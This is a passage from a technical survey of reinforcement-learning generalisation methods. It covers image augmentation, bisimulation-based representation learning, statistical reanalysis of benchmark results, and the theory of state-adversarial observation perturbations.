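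$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (Q_m - y)^2 = (\bar{Q} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (Q_m - \bar{Q})^2$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of the estimates $Q_m$. The loss therefore penalises disagreement between shifted copies without a separate term for it. For a given target, the expected loss is the same for every $M$, and a larger $M$ only makes the gradient less noisy. A larger $K$ steadies the target: if shifts make the next estimate vary with variance $\sigma^2$, they add $\gamma^2\sigma^2/K$ to the target's variance. In the researchers' tests, larger values of both generally raised scores, especially on harder tasks.

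They also tested whether shifts reduce overfitting, by training SAC with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Without shifts, scores fell as the encoder grew, except on the Walker Walk task, where every encoder did poorly. With shifts, all the encoders did about equally well. Replacing one update on 512 transitions with four updates on 128 each let DrQ learn from fewer environment steps, whereas without augmentation the same change worsened overfitting on some tasks.

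### Other uses of altered images

The simplest alternative alters the inputs without changing the loss. Laskin, Lee and colleagues called this RAD in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) and tested it with ten alterations, including crops, flips, rotations, colour jitter and cutout, which covers a patch of the image. DrQ with $K = M = 1$ is the same method, apart from its settings and choice of alteration. RAD alters every frame in a stack in the same way, because the agent infers speeds from the differences between frames and shifting each frame differently would look like motion.

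Random crops helped most on Walker Walk. A crop moves the picture and hides its border, so Laskin and colleagues separated the two effects and found that nearly all the benefit came from the movement. Without augmentation, the encoder's activity centred on the walker's forward knee, and with crops it spread along whole edges of the body.

RAD also works on sensor readings, which it multiplies by random factors that preserve their signs. This raised SAC's mean return on a simulated walker from −383 to 806, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were four runs and the standard deviations were above 700.

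DrAC, which Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues proposed for PPO, keeps the original images in the main loss and adds a penalty when an alteration changes the policy or the value:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha_r\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s,\nu))\big) + \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2\right]$$

The first term in the bracket measures how much the alteration changes the action probabilities, and $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the main loss on original images also keeps PPO's probability ratios steady, because altered images would disturb them just as dropout does. A version called UCB-DrAC chooses between alterations during training, favouring those that have led to high returns.

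Mixreg, by Wang, Kang and colleagues, makes no claim that an alteration preserves values. It blends two observations and blends their training targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$ and targets of 10 and 2, the blended image gets a target of 7.6. Such an image would not appear in the game, but training on it pushes the network towards values that change evenly between observations.

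Kimin Lee and colleagues (2020) put a convolutional layer with random weights in front of the network and redrew the weights throughout training. The layer changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes, so the agent can't rely on a particular colour scheme. Korkmaz points out that this alters the observation only if the random layer comes first. A random layer placed deeper perturbs the network's hidden features.

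Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, use altered images to train the encoder directly. CURL makes two random crops of each observation. One encoder turns the first crop into a vector $q$, and a slowly updated copy of that encoder turns the second into a vector $k_+$. The other observations in the batch supply vectors $k_i$ that should not match. With a learned matrix $W$, the contrastive loss is

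$$L_q = -\ln\frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right match. With four candidates and equal similarities, it is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the right match has similarity 2 and the other three have 0, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. The loss does not depend on rewards, so it separates any two observations that look different, even when the same action is best for both. CURL's value and policy networks also train on the crops, which makes it harder to tell how much the contrastive loss contributes.

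The table gives mean scores on six Control Suite tasks after 100,000 steps. The last column is for an agent that receives the simulator's positions and velocities instead of images.

| Task | Plain SAC | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 200 | 582 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reacher Easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
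| Cheetah Run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker Walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 913 | 746 |

CURL, RAD and DrQ each at least doubled plain SAC's score on every task. RAD beat CURL on every task without a contrastive loss, which suggests that much of CURL's gain came from its crops, although RAD itself used crops only on Walker Walk and a different kind of shift elsewhere. RAD and DrQ each scored higher than the other on three tasks. After 500,000 steps, their scores were within 13 points of each other on five tasks, and RAD led by 728 to 660 on Cheetah Run. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that DrQ's extra averaging helps, though the DrQ paper's tests of $K$ and $M$ are better controlled. All these agents were tested in the environment they trained in, so the scores are evidence of faster learning but not of a smaller generalisation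 gap.

### Alterations that change the right action

Image classifiers train on mirrored photographs because a mirrored cat is still a cat. In a game, however, a flip can reverse the correct action. If the agent should move left to catch a ball, it should move right in the mirrored image, so $Q(f(s),\text{right}) = Q(s,\text{left})$, where $f$ is the flip. Augmentation that doesn't also switch the action would teach the network that moving left is good in both images. Kostrikov and colleagues chose shifts partly because many alterations common in image classification would not preserve the reward.

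Whether a detail matters can also depend on the reward. In *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and Zhang (2025) give the example of a maze with a red zone. The agent needs to know where the zone is if entering it reduces the reward by a point, but can ignore it if there is no penalty. An alteration that hides the zone would therefore be harmful only when there is a penalty, although the maze looks identical in both cases.

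Results from ProcGen, the suite of games with generated levels, show how much the choice matters. Laskin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100 or 200 levels for 20 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels. Each score is a mean over three runs.

| Game and training levels | Plain PPO | Crop | Coloured cutout | Rotation | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
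| BigFish, 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BigFish, 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot, 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| StarPilot, 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 15.7 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper, 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Jumper, 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

In BigFish, training with crops on 100 levels gave a higher score than plain PPO on 200. Random convolution cut the score by about half or more in both BigFish and StarPilot, perhaps because colour helps the agent tell objects apart. In Jumper, where the agent must find its way through new layouts, every alteration tested scored lower than plain PPO when both used 200 training levels.

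Even an alteration that preserves the correct action can disrupt learning if it makes the target noisy. The network's estimate for the next image may change a great deal when that image changes colour, especially early in training, and the noise then enters the estimates for earlier states. DrQ reduces it by averaging over $K$ copies. SVEA, a method by Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), avoids most of it by keeping strong alterations out of the target:

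$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(s,a;\theta) - y\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(f(s,\nu),a;\theta) - y\right)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The network still learns to assign the right value to the altered image, but its training target never depends on that image. This removes noise from the target, but it can't correct for an alteration that changes which action is right.

### The reanalysis with one hundred runs

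The published gains on Atari were measured over too few runs. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 games. Researchers usually report the median score over games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. DrQ raised the median of its base agent from 5.8% to 26.8% over five runs. Srinivas and colleagues reported 17.5% for CURL over 20 runs, compared with 16.1% for its base agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow.

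Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of these agents and several others 100 times on every game. They found that the median varied so much between runs that measuring it well takes about 50 to 100 runs. They also found that the published CURL score came from the best of ten evaluations during training, which favours lucky results. When they scored Data-Efficient Rainbow, CURL's base agent, in the same way, it did far better than the published CURL result, so CURL's advantage disappeared.

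The result for DrQ is less clear-cut. Its published evaluation made the agent take a random action 5% of the time, compared with a standard 0.1%. Using standard settings and five runs, Agarwal and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that DrQ's lead over Data-Efficient Rainbow was between 1 and 21 percentage points, compared with a published lead of 10.7 points. Korkmaz cites the reanalysis as evidence that the relative performance of both methods falls with more runs, but DrQ's results under standard settings are better read as showing a remaining lead whose size five runs are too few to estimate precisely.

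The same researchers re-examined existing runs on the Control Suite. The confidence intervals of nine image-based methods, including CURL, RAD and DrQ, overlapped heavily, and most methods did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. This puts the order of CURL, RAD and DrQ in doubt, but not the large gains over plain SAC, which was not among the nine.

On ProcGen, with ten runs in each of 16 games, Mixreg and UCB-DrAC both outperformed PPO overall. However, on a randomly chosen game, a run of UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating a run of prioritised level replay, which chooses the order of training levels without altering any images.

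### Changes that training did not sample

Augmentation protects an agent only against changes that resemble the ones sampled during training. Laskin and colleagues tested this in a modified CoinRun, where agents trained on 500 levels with half of the visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout helped more than crops, but in BigFish crops were best and random convolution was among the worst. The best alteration depends on how the test differs from training, so a designer has to guess that difference in advance.

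Even within the sampled family, this training protects only on average, because a large error on one of the 81 equally likely shifts adds little to the mean loss.

A theorem by Xie and Zhang relates the loss of return to how much of the test distribution the agent has trained on. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a randomly drawn condition belongs to the training set, and assume that training draws conditions in the same proportions as the test does. The test return is then a mixture of the return on training conditions and the return on all others:

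$$J_{\text{test}} = \rho J_{\text{train}} + (1-\rho)J_{\text{other}}$$

If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, every return lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The two returns on the right can therefore differ by at most twice that limit, which gives

$$J_{\text{test}} \ge J_{\text{train}} - (1-\rho)\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, covering 95% of conditions guarantees a loss of at most 10 points, when the largest possible return is 100. Covering half guarantees a loss of at most 100, which is not a useful guarantee. Five hundred levels cover almost none of the conditions when the generator can make a practically unlimited number of levels. The bound is very loose, since agents sometimes succeed on new levels, but it shows that this success depends on similarities between levels that coverage alone doesn't capture. Augmentation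 raises coverage only if the altered images also occur in the test, and shifting an image of a known level does not produce a new layout.

Xie and Zhang also object that hand-picked alterations build human assumptions into training, and they propose a method without them. Two agents train side by side, and each encodes its observations with both its own encoder and the other's, producing two vectors. Each agent learns to act the same way on both vectors, while adjusting both encoders so that the other agent's policy reacts differently to them. On eight hard ProcGen games with 500 training levels, each agent's test score, averaged over training, was about 5.5, compared with 2.9 for PPO. About 70% of the gain came from two games, BigFish and FruitBot, and both agents did worse than PPO in CaveFlyer. The experiments used three seeds and did not include an agent trained with augmentation, so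 they don't show whether the method does better than random shifts or crops.

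## State representations shaped by behavioural similarity

Data augmentation relies on a designer to guess which differences between images are irrelevant. The regularisers in this section infer this from the task, by comparing the rewards and later states that follow from each state. They train the encoder to give two states nearby representations if they require the same behaviour, however different they look.

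### The bisimulation metric

The underlying idea comes from the theory of concurrent processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the original hope, which was to replace a large MDP with an essentially equivalent one that has far fewer states. Exact equality is too brittle for this, because a tiny error in an estimated probability separates two states that behave alike. The bisimulation metric measures how different they are instead:

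$$d_{\sim}(x,y) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(x,a) - R(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\sim}\big(P(\cdot|x,a),\, P(\cdot|y,a)\big) \Big]$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance one can get by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other. If $x$ leads with certainty to $u$ and $y$ to $v$, then $W$ is $d_\sim(u,v)$. The definition of $d_\sim$ is recursive, like the Bellman equation, and can be solved in a similar way, by starting with all distances at zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until they converge.

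The maximum makes this a worst case over the agent's own actions. Two states count as different if any action distinguishes them, including one that no sensible agent would take. In return, the metric limits how far apart the optimal values can be:

$$|V^*(x) - V^*(y)| \le d_\sim(x,y)$$

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, considered this too pessimistic for many problems and averaged over the actions of a given policy $\pi$ instead. With $R^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ as the expected reward and the next-state distribution under that policy, the on-policy metric and its bound are

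$$d_\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot|x),\, P^\pi(\cdot|y)\big), \qquad |V^\pi(x) - V^\pi(y)| \le d_\pi(x,y)$$

An example adapted from Castro shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that every action in states $s$ and $t$ leaves the state unchanged. Action $a$ earns 1 in $s$ and 0 in $t$, while action $b$ earns 0 in $s$ and 1 in $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Under the classical metric, the rewards in $s$ and $t$ differ by 1 for either action, so the distance between the states satisfies $d = 1 + 0.9d$, which gives $d = 10$.

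| Metric | Value of $s$ | Value of $t$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, with optimal values | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On-policy, for the optimal policy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| On-policy, for a policy that always takes $a$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The classical bound holds here but is useless, since it allows the two values to differ by 10 when they are equal. The on-policy bound is exact for both policies. But under the optimal policy, the on-policy metric puts $s$ and $t$ at distance zero, although they require opposite actions. If an encoder gave both states the same vector, the agent would have to act the same way in both, and its average return over the two would be at most 5. A representation used to choose actions therefore sometimes has to separate states with equal values.

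The classical metric assigns distance zero to two exact copies of a state, even though a policy that acts well in one and badly in the other gives them different values. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner et al., 2021) points out that the metric may therefore be uninformative about the policy an agent is following. It also estimates that the computation needed in practice scales roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions, which rules the metric out for images.

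Merging states that are close but not identical adds an error to the values. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that if all states in a group lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other under the on-policy metric, the value computed for the group differs from the true value by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 20, while the largest possible value is 100, so even small distances give a fairly weak guarantee over long horizons.

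### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the on-policy metric into a training loss. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that the distance between two vectors equals the on-policy distance between the two states. Each update pairs a batch of transitions from the replay memory with a shuffled copy of itself. For a pair of states with vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

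$$J(\phi) = \Big( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

The bars mark vectors that the algorithm treats as constants. $\hat P$ is a learned dynamics model that predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution, and $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. If the components are independent, $W_2^2$ is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the standard deviations. Suppose the current vectors are 3 apart, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the predicted next vectors have means 2 apart and equal standard deviations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target distance is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3$, so the update moves the two current vectors closer together. The algorithm trains the policy (with SAC), the encoder and the dynamics model in turn.

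Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, the best performer was generally a method that learns to reconstruct the image. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC performed as well as before while the other methods began to do worse, and with natural videos DBC did substantially better than they did. An agent trained with the circles also coped with videos that were not in its training. In a simulated highway drive with 20 other vehicles, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output. The comparison used only three seeds, and DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP.

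Such a representation depends on the training reward, which determines the tasks it can be reused for. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking, then froze it and trained new policies to stand and to run. They expect no such transfer from walking to picking up objects, because a walking robot's reward does not depend on objects and so gives the encoder no training signal to represent them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise concludes that bisimulation is better suited to learning with a known reward than to pretraining for unknown tasks.

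### MICo and distances from samples

DBC's formula for $W_2$ assumes that transitions are Gaussian. Castro and colleagues avoided both the assumption and the dynamics model by drawing the two next states independently instead of pairing them optimally:

$$U^\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P^\pi(\cdot|x),\; y' \sim P^\pi(\cdot|y)}\big[U^\pi(x',y')\big]$$

This is the ordinary value equation for a larger task whose states are pairs of states and whose reward is the difference between the two rewards. Standard temporal-difference methods can therefore learn it from sampled transitions, and they are guaranteed to converge if the distances are stored in a table and rewards depend only on the state. The MICo distance between two states also bounds the difference between their values under $\pi$.

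Independent draws have an odd side effect, which is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states. State $x$ earns 1 and then leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, and $y$ earns nothing and never changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 1.82 and 0, and $U(x,y)$ is also 1.82. But $U(x,x)$ is 1.06, because two independent copies of $x$ may part ways at the next step. Ordinary distances between vectors can't represent this, so the method uses the vectors' lengths for the self-distances and the angle $\theta$ between them for the rest:

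$$U_\phi(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\phi(x)\|^2 + \|\phi(y)\|^2\big) + \beta\,\theta(\phi(x),\phi(y))$$

The loss is the squared difference between $U_\phi(x,y)$ and the target $|r_x - r_y| + \gamma U_{\bar\phi}(x',y')$, where $\bar\phi$ is a target network as in DQN. The angle alone corresponds to the distance minus half of each self-distance. In the example, this reduced distance is 1.29, which is less than the difference in values, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the directions of the vectors. In randomly generated MDPs, though, the reduced distance did bound the difference on average.

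Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five agents, from DQN to much stronger ones, and it improved each agent's overall score across 60 Atari games with five seeds. On 12 image-based control tasks, SAC with the MICo loss performed best. Replacing DBC's loss with MICo's raised DBC only to the level of plain SAC, an early sign that DBC's own loss could hurt performance.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

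Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of equal values that require different actions. Their policy similarity metric replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the optimal policy's action probabilities:

$$d^*(x,y) = D\big(\pi^*(\cdot|x),\, \pi^*(\cdot|y)\big) + \gamma\, W_{d^*}\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|x),\, P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|y)\big)$$

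For discrete actions, $D$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical choices and 1 for choices with no overlap. In the earlier example, the optimal actions in $s$ and $t$ differ at every step, so the distance is 10, whereas the on-policy bisimulation metric gave 0.

The metric also comes with a guarantee about transfer. Suppose an agent in a new environment finds the most similar state $\tilde x_y$ in a familiar environment for each state $y$ and copies the optimal action from there. The discounted total of its disagreements with the optimal policy is then at most

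$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, d^*(\tilde x_y, y)$$

At distance zero, the copied policy is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 19. The disagreement can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. Finding the most similar state also requires the new environment's optimal policy, which an agent would not have. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compute the metric between training environments and rely on the encoder to generalise.

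A contrastive loss like CURL's trains the encoder, but it matches states from two different environments rather than two crops of one image. A similarity $\Gamma = \exp(-d^*/\beta)$ weights the pairs. For each state $y$, the loss pulls the most similar state from the other environment towards it and pushes the remaining states away with weight $1-\Gamma$, so it hardly pushes near matches away.

The main test was a simple game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle from exactly the right distance. The game has 286 versions, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The agents trained on 18 of these by imitating optimal play. The 18 were spread widely, bunched together or chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of the other 268 versions that the agents solved, averaged over 100 runs.

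| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and L2 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding bisimulation to random convolution made the agents worse in all three settings. Before the jump, rewards depend on the block's distance from the start, not on the obstacle's position, so the bisimulation metric matches states equally far from the start even when only some of them call for a jump. Policy similarity instead matches states equally far from the obstacle. The contrastive loss mattered as much as the metric. When Agarwal and colleagues instead trained ordinary vector distances to match the policy similarity metric, the score in the wide setting fell from 87.0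 to 17.5. *PAMD* (2026) also argues that the results of bisimulation methods depend on how the chosen vector distance interacts with the distance it has to represent.

In a version of the game with coloured obstacles, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but hit green ones, so altering the colours could change the right action. Random convolution now hurt generalisation because it taught the agent to ignore colour, while policy similarity still helped.

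For image-based control, Agarwal and colleagues added their loss to DrQ, then trained the agent with two background videos and tested it on 30 others. They had no optimal policies, so they computed the metric from policies that DrQ had already learned. With five seeds, the new loss raised the mean score on all six tasks compared with a DrQ agent that started from the same policies. For example, the score rose from 709 to 829 on Walker Walk and from 219 to 282 on Cheetah Run.

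Korkmaz objects that most of this evidence comes from outside the standard benchmarks, and knows of no other paper that used the jumping game. The objection is fair for comparisons with other methods, but benchmarks that train and test in the same environment can't measure transfer between environments. A more serious limitation of the jumping results is that the agents imitated optimal play. The metric itself works with imperfect policies, since generalisation stayed near its best when Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

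### Collapse, explosion and moving targets

If an agent has seen no reward yet, every reward difference is zero, and setting all distances to zero satisfies the bisimulation recursion. The encoder can then bring the loss to zero by mapping every state to the same point, which is called representation collapse. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that this can happen early in training on tasks with sparse rewards, before the agent has reached the states whose rewards would separate the others. The policy then can't act differently in different states, which makes the reward harder to find.

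The opposite failure is that the vectors' lengths explode. The target contains the dynamics model's predictions, which DBC doesn't bound. If two vectors are 2 apart and the model predicts next vectors 2.5 apart, the target with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 2.25 even when the rewards are equal. The encoder then moves the vectors further apart, and the next predictions may grow with them. True distances are bounded. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no two states are more than 100 apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use such a bound to constrain the vectors' lengths.

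To counter collapse, they add training signals that don't depend on the task's reward. The agent earns a bonus for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, and the encoder must retain enough information to infer which action led from one state to the next. With these changes, their agent solved tasks with distracting backgrounds and sparse rewards where earlier methods failed.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces observed reward differences with differences between predicted rewards and proves that the distances can't all be zero. The proof assumes that the predictions contain random error, so some of the separation it guarantees may reflect that error and not real differences between states. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a method for planning with learned world models, drops the reward term and compares only the dynamics. The recursion alone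 would then give every pair of states a distance of zero, so other parts of training have to keep the states apart.

On-policy metrics also change whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues prove that their metric converges if the policy keeps improving towards the optimum. In practice, the encoder, the policy and the dynamics model all change together. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also note that DBC's mixture of distance measures violates the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists.

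Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, add that the rewards in the loss come from a replay memory filled by older policies. Using sampled rewards instead of expected ones creates a further bias. Under a policy that picks $a$ or $b$ at random, states $s$ and $t$ in the earlier example have the same expected reward, 0.5. But half the time, two sampled rewards differ by 1, so the average difference is 0.5. RAP, a later method by Chen and Pan, corrects for this by subtracting the variance of each reward from the mean squared difference. Here the mean squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, which leaves zero, the squared difference between the expected rewards.

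Using an on-policy metric to filter out backgrounds is also circular. The classical metric puts two images of the same situation at distance zero whatever the background, because the background does not change the rewards that follow from any action. Luo and colleagues show that the on-policy metric guarantees this only if the policy already ignores the background. A policy that reacts to the background can earn different rewards against different backgrounds, and the metric then separates images that differ only in background.

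### Separating the metric from the rest of the agent

Methods of this kind usually combine the metric with other changes to the network and the loss, so a higher return doesn't show that the metric caused it. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with plain SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise, using simulated robots with either sensor readings (12 seeds) or images (5 seeds) as input. SimSR, which compares the directions of vectors scaled to length 1, did best on most tasks with sensor readings, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven, while SAC and DeepMDP performed well without a metric. DBC's original tests with video backgrounds had compared it with DeepMDP and several other methods, but not with plain SAC.

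The researchers then added layer normalisation to the encoder's output on six tasks with sensor readings. The table shows the averages of their reported scores on those tasks. A self-prediction loss trains the encoder to make its next vector predictable from its current vector and the action. "DBC with capped lengths" is Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's method without its exploration bonus or action inference.

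| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction loss | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with capped lengths | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

Normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average and brought it level with SimSR, which already normalises its vectors. SimSR did much worse without its self-prediction loss. Its lead in the main comparison therefore seems to come largely from normalisation and self-prediction. The settings came from earlier work on images, so better tuning might help some of the other metric methods.

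Returns are only indirect evidence about what an encoder ignores, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance between vectors for the same situation with different noise, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the average distance between vectors for two random observations. The denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

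An encoder that ignores the noise completely scores 1, and one with average distances of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. The researchers trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone, and adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. The experiments used the same kind of noise in training and testing. They left out the policy similarity metric, which is meant to match states across environments, so the comparison does not cover its results on the jumping game.

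Most earlier studies of metric methods used grey background videos, which were a weak test. Luo and colleagues found these videos hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Even when the test videos were new, plain SAC lost little of its return. Coloured videos caused larger losses, and all seven methods struggled when trained with one still image behind the robot and tested with another. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition when the noise was the same in training and testing.

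## Penalising the worst nearby observation

Small changes to an observation, chosen by an optimiser to mislead an agent, can do more harm than far larger changes such as background videos or random pixel noise. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel in Pong by at most one brightness level out of 255, and a DQN agent's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. They also developed a theory of such attacks and derived a regulariser from it. During training, the algorithm looks for the allowed observation that most changes the agent's choice of action, and penalises the size of that change.

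### The state-adversarial MDP

In a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), $B(s)$ is the set of observations the agent may receive in state $s$. The adversary $\nu$ chooses one of them, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that steers by GPS. A wrong reading doesn't move the car, but it can make the car turn into a wall. In their experiments, the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel or sensor reading.

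The adversary bases its choice only on the current state, but it knows the policy and can exploit the policy's weak points. It can therefore do more harm than the sensor errors in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the standard model of imperfect observation, where errors occur with fixed probabilities regardless of the agent's policy.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

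$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\right]$$

Only the policy receives the false observation $\hat s$, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state $s$. Applying the right-hand side to any two value estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to the same solution from any starting point.

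When the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its rewards are the negatives of the agent's. Ordinary MDPs have a deterministic policy that is best in every state, so some deterministic adversary is the worst for the agent in every state. The agent's problem is harder because the adversary adapts to whatever policy the agent adopts.

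### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one. The table gives the values of states 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

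| Policy | Without an adversary | Under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary, earning 1 at every step. The adversary defeats it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then makes the wrong choice between staying and moving in every state. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns half as much without an adversary, but the adversary can't reduce that, because the agent's actions don't depend on what it sees.

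Six of the eight deterministic policies depend on the observation, and all six earn nothing under attack. The other two, always staying and always moving, each do worse than the coin toss in at least one of the three states. By contrast, an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any random one.

Allowing random policies does not give a single best policy either. Always staying earns the maximum of 100 from states 2 and 3. To match that, a policy must stay when it sees state 2 or 3, and also when it sees state 1, because the adversary could otherwise show it state 1 to make it move. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. An optimal policy in the usual sense, one that is best from every state, therefore need not exist. If the requirement is instead to have the highest worst-case expected value over the starting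 states, *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that finite problems do have such a policy.

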